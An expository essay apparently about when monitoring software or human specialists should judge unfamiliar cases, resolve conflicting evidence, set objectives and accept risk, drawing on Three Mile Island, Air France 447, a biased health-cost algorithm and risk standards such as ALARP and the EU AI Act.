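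A specialist's skill will vary between tasks within the same job. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, and auditors may be much better with accounts receivable than with signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. An organisation that sends every strange case to "the specialist" may be sending many of them to someone with no relevant skill.

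Still, this doesn't mean that a new case should stay with the machine. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for using an algorithm include a body of similar cases and a low likelihood that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete. A new case fails to meet at least the first condition. If neither the monitor nor the specialist has grounds for a confident answer, it may be better to slow or stop the process while someone investigates, provided that stopping is safe.

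### How a monitor can flag what it was not built for

A specialist can help with an unfamiliar case only if a person or an automated monitor identifies it as unfamiliar. When a monitor does this, engineers call it out-of-distribution detection. A common approach is to measure how much a new case differs from the cases used to build the monitor.

Looking at each reading separately is often not enough. Suppose heart rate and breathing rate usually rise and fall together, with a correlation *r* of 0.8. One patient's heart rate is 1.5 standard deviations above average and his breathing rate is 1.5 below. Neither reading is unusual, but the combination is. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the two readings in standard deviations from their averages, a distance that allows for the correlation is

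*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*rz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *r*²).

For this patient, *D*² is 22.5. If both readings had been 1.5 standard deviations above average, it would have been only 2.5. Assuming the readings follow a joint normal distribution, about 29% of ordinary cases exceed 2.5, but only about one in 77,000 exceeds 22.5. The monitor can refer any case above a chosen threshold to staff. If the ward set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary patient-hours exceeded it, staff would receive about seven referrals a day for patients with nothing unusual happening.

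A monitor without a check of this kind may give its most confident answers on the cases it is least fit to judge. Many monitors use a model that sorts cases into two groups and reports a probability. Suppose a developer trains one on equal numbers of stable and deteriorating patients, using only pulse pressure, the difference between the highest and lowest blood pressure in each heartbeat. It averages 45 millimetres of mercury in stable patients and 30 in deteriorating ones, with a standard deviation of about 7 in both groups. For a pulse pressure of *x*, the best model is then

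probability of deterioration = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(37.5 − *x*))).

The model gives a typical deteriorating patient, with a pulse pressure of 30, a probability of deterioration of about 90%. The man with the pump has almost no pulse, so his pulse pressure might be 5, and the model gives him a probability above 99.9% while he sits up and talks. This probability only compares how well he fits the two groups. He is much more like a deteriorating patient than a stable one, but a distance check would flag him because he is not much like either. Only about one deteriorating patient in 5,000 would have a reading that low.

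Developers can also train several models separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This helps when the models handle cases missing from their data differently. If they all learned the same rule from the same patients, as they would in the pulse example, they will all give the same wrong answer.

Detection is harder with images and text. Comparing raw pixels or words reveals little, so developers often measure the distance between a model's internal summaries of its inputs. A model learns to keep what helped with its original task, so its summaries may drop the detail that makes a case new. None of these methods can flag a patient whose only unusual feature is missing from the data.

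### Testing whether experts use something extra

When a patient's situation is unfamiliar, an organisation needs to know whether its specialists use information that the machine lacks. Comparing their accuracy with the machine's won't show this. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) give a simple illustration in which an outcome depends on two things. An algorithm measures one exactly and has no data on the other, while an expert sees both but judges each only as high or low. The algorithm may predict better overall, yet the expert still has information that the algorithm could use.

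The ExpertTest method needs past cases that record the inputs available to the algorithm, the expert's decision and the outcome. It starts by pairing cases whose inputs are identical or as close as possible. In the hospital data, for instance, it pairs patients whom the algorithm cannot distinguish.

The next step is to count the expert's errors across all the pairs and make many copies of the record. In each copy, a computer tosses a coin for every pair and swaps the expert's two decisions if it lands heads. Suppose a doctor admitted a patient who needed urgent treatment and sent home another who recovered. Swapping those decisions adds two errors. If she admitted both, swapping changes nothing.

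If the expert used only the algorithm's inputs, she had no basis for telling the members of a pair apart, so the real record should do no better than a typical shuffled copy. In statistical terms, the test's null hypothesis is that the outcome and the expert's decision are independent once the inputs are known. The test statistic is

τ = (shuffled copies with fewer errors than the real record) / (all shuffled copies),

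with a coin toss to settle each tie. A τ close to zero means that chance would rarely produce decisions as good as the expert's, which is evidence that she used something else. If the pairs are not identical, part of her success could come from small differences in the inputs, so adding more distant pairs gives the test more data but makes it less trustworthy.

Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine inputs, including pulse, blood pressure and blood tests. An admission counted as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge counted as an error if the patient died or returned to hospital in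 that time.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted among those who needed it | Sent home among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

On these figures, the score looks at least as good as the doctors. Admitting only patients with a score above 1 would avoid roughly 50 unnecessary admissions per 1,000 patients, but would send home about four more who needed care. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a serious bleed than to admit someone unnecessarily.

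ExpertTest showed, as this comparison could not, that the doctors were almost certainly using something outside the nine inputs. Among 1,000 pairs with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have increased errors in 42 pairs, reduced them in 2, and made no difference in the other 956. If the doctors had been guessing within pairs, about half of the 44 swaps that mattered should have reduced errors. None of the 1,000 shuffled copies had as few errors as the real record.

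The doctors may, for example, have asked patients about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score ignores these drugs, and they may be missing from the medical record too. This is like Meehl's broken-leg case, except that the doctor has to think to ask. If the hospital added blood thinners to the score, it could run the test again and see whether the doctors still had an advantage.

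The extra information was modest. The doctors made about 40 fewer errors among 2,000 patients than guessing within pairs would have. Their decisions could also have affected the outcomes. Patients can receive urgent treatment in hospital only if they are admitted, so a patient sent home by mistake who recovered without returning would count as a correct discharge, making the doctors look better than they were. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not deal with decisions that change the outcome. They reduced the problem here by counting returns to hospital, and a separate specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment.

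A positive result justifies consulting the specialist about cases like those in the test, but it doesn't show how to combine her judgement with the score. The method also becomes harder to use as the number of inputs grows, because close matches become scarce. A case outside all prior experience has no matches. ExpertTest can therefore support assigning people the familiar cases with missing facts, but it doesn't test the claim about new situations.

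### How fast machines are improving at new tasks

Any claim about what machines can't do in unfamiliar situations also needs a date. ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the paper that introduced the test.

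ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% by September with the standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and the standard one lets the model keep notes as it plays. With another harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9%. It also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them.

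The gap between the two scores shows how much depends on the set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. An organisation that tests a monitor on new situations should therefore test the complete system it plans to use, since the same model may do far better or worse with different memory settings.

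These results are good evidence that software can cope with some new situations, but much weaker evidence that it could do so in a hospital or a chemical plant. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize itself cautions that closed, deterministic puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same position always has the same result, whereas two patients with the same readings may respond differently to the same drug.

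The games also come close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning, because they are perfectly regular and the player sees the effect of each move at once. A mistake adds only a few moves, so players can sensibly learn the rules by trial and error. But a doctor can't give a patient five drugs in turn to find out how his illness works, and a plant operator can't open a valve just to see what happens.

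A more important difference for monitoring is that every game in the test is new and the player has to treat it as new, whereas a ward monitor processes thousands of ordinary hours and must detect the one that isn't ordinary. A model could explore a strange environment very well and still apply its usual rule to the man with the pump. A more relevant test would build a monitor from data that excludes every patient with a particular condition, then give those patients both to the monitor and to doctors who had never treated the condition. It would compare how often each identified a case as unfamiliar and how well each then judged it.

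## Resolving conflicting evidence

Sources can also conflict in a familiar situation. When a finger sensor reading conflicts with a recent blood sample, any doctor knows that either the sensor has slipped or the patient has worsened, but the difficulty is finding out which. The proposal assigns this task to specialists, although machines already resolve many such disagreements without help.

### How machines settle disagreements

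The simplest method is voting. The Airbus A330 takes three separate airspeed readings using Pitot probes, small tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigators' account of the loss of Air France Flight 447, the aircraft's flight control computers normally use the middle value. If one speed differs too much from the other two, they reject it and average the remaining pair. If those two also differ too much, the computers reject both and withdraw some of the automatic protections that keep the aircraft within safe limits.

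Comparing each reading with the middle of the three works well when one probe fails. Suppose an aircraft is flying at 272 knots and ice in one probe reduces that probe's reading to 97. The middle value hardly changes, and the computers discard the bad reading. If ice blocks two probes in the same way, the middle value drops to about 97 and the only correct reading becomes the outlier.

The A330's three airspeed systems work independently of each other, but ice in a cloud can affect the probes of all three. If each probe had a 1% chance of failing on a flight and the failures were independent, two or more would fail together on about one flight in 3,400. If a tenth of each probe's failures came from a shared cause such as ice, this would happen on about one flight in 800, even though each probe was as reliable as before.

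The A330's designers anticipated this problem, so the computers also withdraw the protections if the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second. An airliner in cruise can't slow down that quickly, so the measurements must be wrong even if they agree. Software can therefore detect some shared faults if its designers give it a fact about the world to check the sensors against.

Another method is to give more weight to the more reliable source. If two readings *x*₁ and *x*₂ have independent errors with standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, the most precise weighted average is

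(*x*₁/*σ*₁² + *x*₂/*σ*₂²) / (1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²).

Suppose the finger sensor shows an oxygen level of 80%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the blood sample showed 96%, with a standard deviation of 1. If the sensor has slipped, its reading is worthless and the blood sample is the better guide. If the patient has suddenly worsened, his oxygen is near 80%. The weighted average of the two readings is 94.4%, which fits neither explanation.

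The two readings are about five standard deviations apart, given the usual errors of both measurements. A gap that large would happen by chance less than once in a million comparisons. Software can easily calculate this and conclude that either the patient or one of the measurements has changed, but it can't determine which from these two numbers.

### When a sensor's silence means nothing

The reason for a disagreement can matter more than the readings themselves. Suppose a fault is present in 1% of cases. A monitor sounds for 95% of faults and gives a false alarm in 2% of cases without one. A second sensor detects 90% of faults and has a false alarm rate of 5%. The monitor sounds and the second sensor stays silent. If their errors are independent, 100,000 cases would divide like this:

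| | Fault present | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Monitor sounds | 950 | 1,980 |
| Monitor sounds and second sensor is silent | 95 | 1,881 |

The fault is present in 95 of the 1,976 cases in the last row, or about 5%. The same calculation in terms of odds is

odds of a fault = (1/99) × (0.95/0.02) × (0.10/0.95) ≈ 0.05.

The last fraction accounts for the second sensor's silence, which is much more common without a fault than with one. If a technician discovers that this sensor cannot detect a fault in these conditions, perhaps because condensation has covered it, the fraction becomes 1, because the sensor would be silent either way. Of the 2,930 cases in which the monitor sounds, 950 have a fault, so the risk is then about 32%. An organisation that stops the process when the risk exceeds 10% should therefore keep it running if the second sensor is working, but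 stop it if the sensor is covered.

Even a suspicion that the second sensor is blind changes the probability of the fault. The probability is about 9% if there is a 10% chance that the sensor is blind, and about 21% if there is a 50% chance.

Adding another sensor can make the estimate of a fault less accurate if it has the same weakness as an existing one. Suppose a third sensor of the same type as the second is also silent. A program that treats the two silences as independent would put the chance of a fault at about 0.5%. If condensation has covered both sensors, the chance is still 32%.

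A specialist can help here by giving a reason to think that a source has become unreliable, or a way to find out. For example, the technician could apply a test signal to the second sensor. The fault is about 5% likely if the sensor responds and about 32% likely if it doesn't. Running this test takes less skill than weighing the two readings by judgement, and the answer is much easier to defend.

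### Three Mile Island

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania relied on an indicator that had this same flaw. Early on 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as designed. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the electric power used to open the valve had gone off, so it would have looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

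The operators also had two readings that seemed to conflict. Pressure in the cooling system was falling, which suggested a leak, but the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank that helps to control the pressure. They had been trained to use that level to judge how much water the system held, and to avoid filling the system completely. They trusted the level and, about four and a half minutes into the accident, cut back the emergency pumps that had automatically started adding water. Steam then formed in the reactor and pushed more water into the pressuriser, which made the system look even fuller.

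The crew had plenty of other evidence of a leak. The drain pipe beyond the valve reached 285°F, and an emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the crew were used to readings near 200°F because a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and they thought the extra heat was left over from when the valve had first opened. An alarm indicated water in the bottom of the reactor building. Later the main cooling pumps shook violently because they were pumping steam as well as water, and the operators switched them off to prevent damage.

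Each clue had a fairly ordinary explanation, but together they were strong evidence. Suppose a crew thinks a leak is 5% likely and then sees four independent clues, each three times as likely with a leak as without one. Any one clue would raise the chance to about 14%, and all four would raise it to about 81%. A crew that explains away each clue as it arrives, and starts again from 5%, will never notice how strong the combined evidence is.

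The valve had been open for 2 hours and 22 minutes when the operators closed a backup valve. Witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was, but by one account it came from a supervisor arriving for the next shift. By then the top of the reactor core was out of the water, and the fuel was badly damaged.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but did not accept operator error as a full explanation. It called their training "greatly deficient" for serious accidents and found the relevant procedures confusing. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The control panel showed the temperature and pressure of the cooling water but did not directly indicate that the water was turning to steam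 at those values. A supplemental view in the same report adds that the plant's procedures gave operators no step-by-step way to work out what was wrong from their instrument readings.

The conflict between level and pressure had occurred before. According to the President's Commission, a relief valve had stuck open in an earlier incident at a plant called Davis-Besse. The level rose while the pressure fell, and operators interfered with the emergency pumps in the same way. There was no serious damage because the plant was running at only 9% power and the operators closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors wrote an internal memorandum warning that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel, but no corrected instructions reached other plants before the accident. A one-line rule on the panel could have passed on what was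 already known about this conflict.

### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard on the night of 1 June 2009 when its airspeed probes failed together, probably because ice crystals blocked them. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots were in charge. The one at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from about 35,000 to 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

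The BEA found that the false speeds lasted for 61 seconds at most. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the second co-pilot said that they had lost the speeds. The procedure for this relied on setting the aircraft's pitch (how far the nose points up or down) and engine thrust, so a crew could fly safely for a while without deciding which speed was right. Neither pilot called for the procedure.

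The displays gave the crew little help. The flight computers had detected the problem with the speeds, but the crew got no message about it. The screen listed only its consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change in control protections. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast.

The stall warning was also confusing, because it stopped while the aircraft was still deep in a stall. The computers treated the stall sensors as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he then pulled the nose up and the warning stopped. Earlier, it had sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it.

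The second co-pilot tried to resolve the conflict by switching his colleague's display to the third source of airspeed. This was reasonable, but that source was still wrong and the original one was about to recover, so the switch kept a false speed on the display for longer.

Both co-pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. But in that exercise the speeds disagreed without the mass of messages that appeared on the real flight, and the pilots knew what was coming. They had practised stalls only at low altitude and had expected the warning. They had no in-flight training in flying by hand at high altitude. Their training had also linked the shaking that precedes a stall with flying too fast, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. The BEA thought the pilot at the controls may have believed they were going too fast.

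Accident reports are a poor guide to how often people fail, because investigators rarely write one about a crew that copes. The BEA looked at earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Like the accident crew, those crews had not used the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant, but the known incidents had ended without serious departures from the flight path. This showed that crews could usually get through a brief loss of airspeed readings without diagnosing it, but the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had taken it as a sign that the risk was under control.

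More time would probably have helped the Air France crew, whose aircraft left its safe limits in less than a minute. But the operators at Three Mile Island had more than two hours and still misread the evidence, so more time is not enough for a specialist who keeps working from the same wrong explanation. In both accidents, the equipment already had the readings needed to identify the problem. The least expensive improvement would have been a display that showed which readings disagreed and what could cause the disagreement.

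### Clinicians who disagree with an AI reading

A doctor who disagrees with an AI system usually has more time than a pilot and can often order another test. *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration*, from the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, describes how clinicians in Danish hospitals work with AI in medical imaging. They pause at unexpected moments, double-check the output, and sometimes refuse to accept a recommendation until they can reconcile it with what they see. Many make their own assessment before looking at the AI's.

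The article describes this behaviour as intelligent adaptation rather than resistance to the technology. That may be right, but the study describes what clinicians do and reports no accuracy figures, so it can't show whether the scans they reread turned out differently, or whether patients would have done better if the clinicians had accepted the AI's reading. The mammogram experiment described earlier shows how doctors perform when they follow bad advice, but an organisation also needs to know what happens when they reject advice.

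Suppose a doctor and an AI system each answer the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 scans.

| | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor correct | 800 | 50 |
| Doctor wrong | 100 | 50 |

The AI is right on 900 scans and the doctor on 850, and they disagree on 150. If the doctor always overrules the AI when they disagree, the combined score is 850, which is worse than using the AI alone. If she could always tell who was right, it would be 950. To improve on the AI, she has to settle more than two-thirds of the disagreements correctly, because the AI is right in two-thirds of them. This calculation treats false alarms and missed diagnoses as equally serious, but they rarely are in medicine.

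New evidence could help more than a longer argument over the same image. If the hospital ordered a further test for each disagreement, and the test gave the right answer four times in five, the combined score would be 920. Only 150 of the 1,000 patients would need the test. Nobody would order it for the patients in the bottom-right cell, because the doctor and the AI agree on them, even though both are wrong.

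The number of scans that both get wrong grows if the doctor copies the AI's mistakes. Suppose she sees its reading first and copies its errors on 30 scans she would otherwise have judged correctly. Both are now wrong on 80 scans, so the highest possible combined score falls to 920, even though the drop in disagreements from 150 to 120 looks like progress. This is a good reason for the Danish clinicians to read the scan first, although Romeo and Conti found that some doctors who do so then cling to their first opinion.

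INSEAD Knowledge describes one radiology department that encouraged its staff to note where they differed from the AI and to discuss the patterns. This could be more useful than winning individual disagreements. If the notes included the eventual diagnosis, the department might discover that the AI is unreliable on scans from one machine, much as the technician discovered the blind sensor. Without the diagnosis, the staff would learn how often they disagree with the AI but not which of them was right.

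### Software that can investigate a conflict

The case for leaving conflicts to people is strongest when the software can only combine the readings it receives. An AI agent with access to other systems could also search the second sensor's maintenance records, compare its behaviour with that of similar sensors elsewhere, send it a test signal and recalculate the chance of a fault. On the ward, the agent could check whether the finger sensor's signal changed when the patient moved, and ask for another blood sample. If what helps is finding out why sources disagree, it doesn't much matter whether a person or a program does it.

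The two accidents also weaken the case for relying on human specialists, because trained people did not supply the insight that the equipment lacked, and even quite simple software could have helped. A program at Three Mile Island could have compared temperature with pressure and reported that the water was boiling. The A330's computers had already detected the fault in the airspeeds.

A person still has an advantage when no system records the decisive evidence, as when a technician remembers that somebody painted over a vent last week. Some investigations also need a person's authority, such as those that involve an invasive test or an expensive shutdown.

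An AI investigator that uses the same model as the monitor it is checking, or the same out-of-date maintenance log, can make the same mistakes, so agreement between the two adds little evidence. A specialist who sees only the AI's summary of the evidence has the same weakness. She is a useful check when she can get at least one piece of evidence that did not come through the system in doubt, such as a blood test run on a different machine.

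An organisation could compare specialists and monitoring software on past cases of conflicting evidence whose causes it now knows. It would give each the readings available at the time, let them ask for further evidence, and record how often they found the cause, how long they took and what they requested. The test should include cases where the obvious explanation was wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island took a high water level to mean that the system was full, and they would have done well on a test where that was always true.

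## Setting objectives and accepting risk

The main argument for having people make the other two judgements, setting objectives and accepting risk, is that someone would need the authority to choose on behalf of the people affected, even if every estimate were perfect. Accuracy still matters to both decisions, because a hospital can misjudge how well a measure reflects its aims or how large a risk is.

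### When cost stood in for health

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm of this kind, using the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified the top 3% for the programme, and asked the family doctors of everyone else above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

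The score was supposed to reflect a patient's need for care, but the software predicted how much the patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost seems a reasonable substitute for need, since sicker people usually need more treatment and insurers already have the cost figures. The software did not use race as an input.

One standard check on such a score is calibration. A score *R* is calibrated for an outcome *Y* if patients with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

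average *Y* given *R*, for Black patients = average *Y* given *R*, for White patients.

The software came close to passing this check when *Y* was cost, and failed it when *Y* was health.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile of scores | 4.8 | 3.8 |

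An automated monitor that compared predicted with actual costs would have reported success every year, even though Black patients had to be considerably sicker than White patients to get the same score. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, competing demands from work, and less trust between Black patients and their doctors. Predicting cost more accurately would have reproduced this gap more closely, not reduced it.

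To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients among those the software automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The doctors who reviewed referrals did little to correct this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the doctors' decisions. Still, it suggests that having specialists review individual cases is a poor way to correct a wrong objective.

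### Choosing an aim and checking a measure

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new predictors on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. They calculated how much of the hospital's costs and illness the 3% of patients ranked highest by each predictor accounted for. They classed the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays as avoidable.

| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
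|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each predictor is the most accurate on the outcome it was trained to predict, so comparing their accuracy doesn't show which one to use. There is some reason to use one of the first two if the programme exists to save money, but the third should be used if it exists to help the sickest patients. The table helps whoever decides by showing that switching from cost to illness almost doubles the share of Black patients and gives up only 4.4 percentage points of total cost. But the hospital's managers, or the public body that pays them, have to decide what the programme is for.

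Once specialists have decided on the aim, software can do much of the work of checking whether a measure still represents it. Every month, it could use blood tests and diagnoses to compare patients with the same score, and raise an alert if one group is consistently sicker. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients after Obermeyer's team contacted it. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The team and the manufacturer then tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

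But somebody had to think to compare the scores with health, and to do so separately by race. Choosing the comparison also takes judgement. A count of chronic conditions treats arthritis and heart failure as equal, and it includes only diagnosed conditions. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94), so more of their illnesses may have gone unrecorded. If so, the real gap was larger than the measured one.

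Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, propose drawing a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which others. For this software, the diagram would show that access to care affects cost separately from health. They point out that several diagrams can fit the same data, so modellers also need experiments and knowledge from outside the dataset. Supplying that knowledge is a good job for specialists. A nurse who knows why some patients miss appointments can explain why a low bill doesn't mean good health, even if she has no authority to change what the programme is for.

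A good measure can also fail because people start working towards it. If the ward judged its monitoring by how quickly staff respond to alerts, staff might learn to silence alerts from the corridor. Response times would improve while patients waited just as long for treatment. Software that recorded both times could show that faster responses were not leading to faster treatment, and the ward's managers would then have to decide what to measure instead.

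### Whether any step is permanently human

Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, argue that some steps, which they call "non-delegable junctures", should stay with people however capable machines become. Their example is qualitative content analysis, in which researchers sort interviews or other texts into categories. An AI agent may suggest a category, but a person accepts, changes or rejects it. They reason that a category is good if a researcher can defend it as an interpretation, and that handing the decision to an AI agent would remove the standard that defines the step.

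Their design enforces this in software. The agent that applies the categories can't start until somebody has recorded that a person validated them, and it can't change the approved version. This avoids relying on a person to notice, during a long session, that an agent has changed the categories.

The argument partly depends on defining a step as properly done only when a human does it. That definition rules out machines, but it doesn't show that the organisation needs the step. The argument works better for objectives than for most other judgements, because a hospital that let software choose its aims would have given up something other than accuracy. The enforcement is also limited, because a locked gate proves only that somebody signed, and a tired person can sign without reading, as many developers do with permission prompts. People may engage more with questions about aims, since developers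 reject an agent's plans far more often than its individual commands, but Lehle and Kaesmayr present no test of their design.

Requiring a human to set objectives also doesn't settle which human should do it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests first. Employees who review cases will usually apply their employer's objective, so the people who can change that objective need to examine it.

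### The steps in accepting a risk

A senior doctor on the ward has to decide whether to move a patient out of a monitoring bed so that someone sicker can have it.

The doctor first needs a description of the residual risk. Suppose the patient has a 1 in 500 chance of a dangerous heart rhythm in the next day. If it happens, he has a 10% chance of dying in a monitored bed and a 30% chance elsewhere. Moving him out of a monitored bed therefore adds 0.2 × 1/500, or a 1 in 2,500 chance of death. The description should include how uncertain this estimate is. If the chance of a dangerous rhythm could be as high as 1 in 50, the added risk could be 1 in 250.

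Next, she compares the risk with a tolerability standard, a limit that the hospital set before this case arose. Suppose it forbids adding more than a 1 in 1,000 risk of death to one patient for another's benefit. The best estimate is within the limit and the pessimistic one exceeds it, so the hospital's rules must also state which estimate to use. Suppose the bed would reduce the sicker patient's risk of death by 1 in 50. Moving the first patient would then save lives on average, even on the pessimistic estimate. But he would bear the risk for someone else's benefit, so the hospital might want such a limit as well as a comparison of total risks and benefits.

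The hospital must also decide who may accept the risk. A junior doctor might be allowed to approve a move that clearly passes, while a consultant decides cases near the limit. Whoever decides should record the estimate, the alternatives considered and the reasons for the choice, so that a colleague can later judge whether a bad outcome came from a poor decision or from chance.

Finally, she sets a date or condition for review. She might accept the risk until eight the next morning, or until the patient feels faint, whichever comes first. If she sets no limit, a decision she made for one night can become the normal arrangement.

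Software could estimate the risk, compare it with the limit, find the right doctor and cancel the acceptance when it expires. It might well do all of this more reliably than people. People would still set the limit, decide on any exceptions, and be responsible for both.

### Three standards for acceptable risk

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually express the same test as reducing a risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. It goes back to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, in which the judge described weighing a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave out a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two. In other words, it may refuse if

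cost of the measure > *k* × value of the harm avoided,

where *k* is greater than 1. The law sets no fixed value for *k*, which generally rises with the risk.

Suppose an extra valve at a chemical plant would cost £90,000 a year and prevent one death every 50 years on average. If the plant values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £40,000 a year, and the valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. With a *k* of 3, the plant would have to fit the valve, because its cost is less than three times the benefit, or £120,000 a year.

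In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, as normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. It generally regards a yearly risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The test of whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) matters most between these limits.

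The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), emphasizes who decides whether to accept a risk. Engineers classify each hazard by the severity and probability of the possible harm, and a matrix combines the two into a risk level. Before anyone is exposed to the hazard, an official of the rank required by the department's acquisition rules must accept the risk.

| Risk level | Example | Who accepts it |
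|---|---|---|
| High | Could kill, and likely to happen sometime in an item's life | The armed service's chief acquisition official |
| Serious | Could kill, unlikely but possible | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Medium | Could kill, so unlikely that it may never happen | The programme manager |
| Low | Negligible harm, unlikely but possible | The programme manager |

A representative of the people who will use the equipment must also agree before an official accepts a high or serious risk. The probability estimate affects who has the authority to accept a risk. The standard's suggested boundary between the second and third rows is one in a million over an item's life. A senior executive decides whether to accept a potentially fatal hazard if its estimated probability is two in a million, but the programme manager decides if the estimate is slightly below one in a million.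 Because the programme manager has a schedule to meet, someone outside the programme should probably check estimates that fall near a boundary.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article sets no general numerical limit and doesn't specify how senior the person judging it must be. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, but for some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two people normally have to verify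 a match before anyone acts on it.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The EU postponed both in an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

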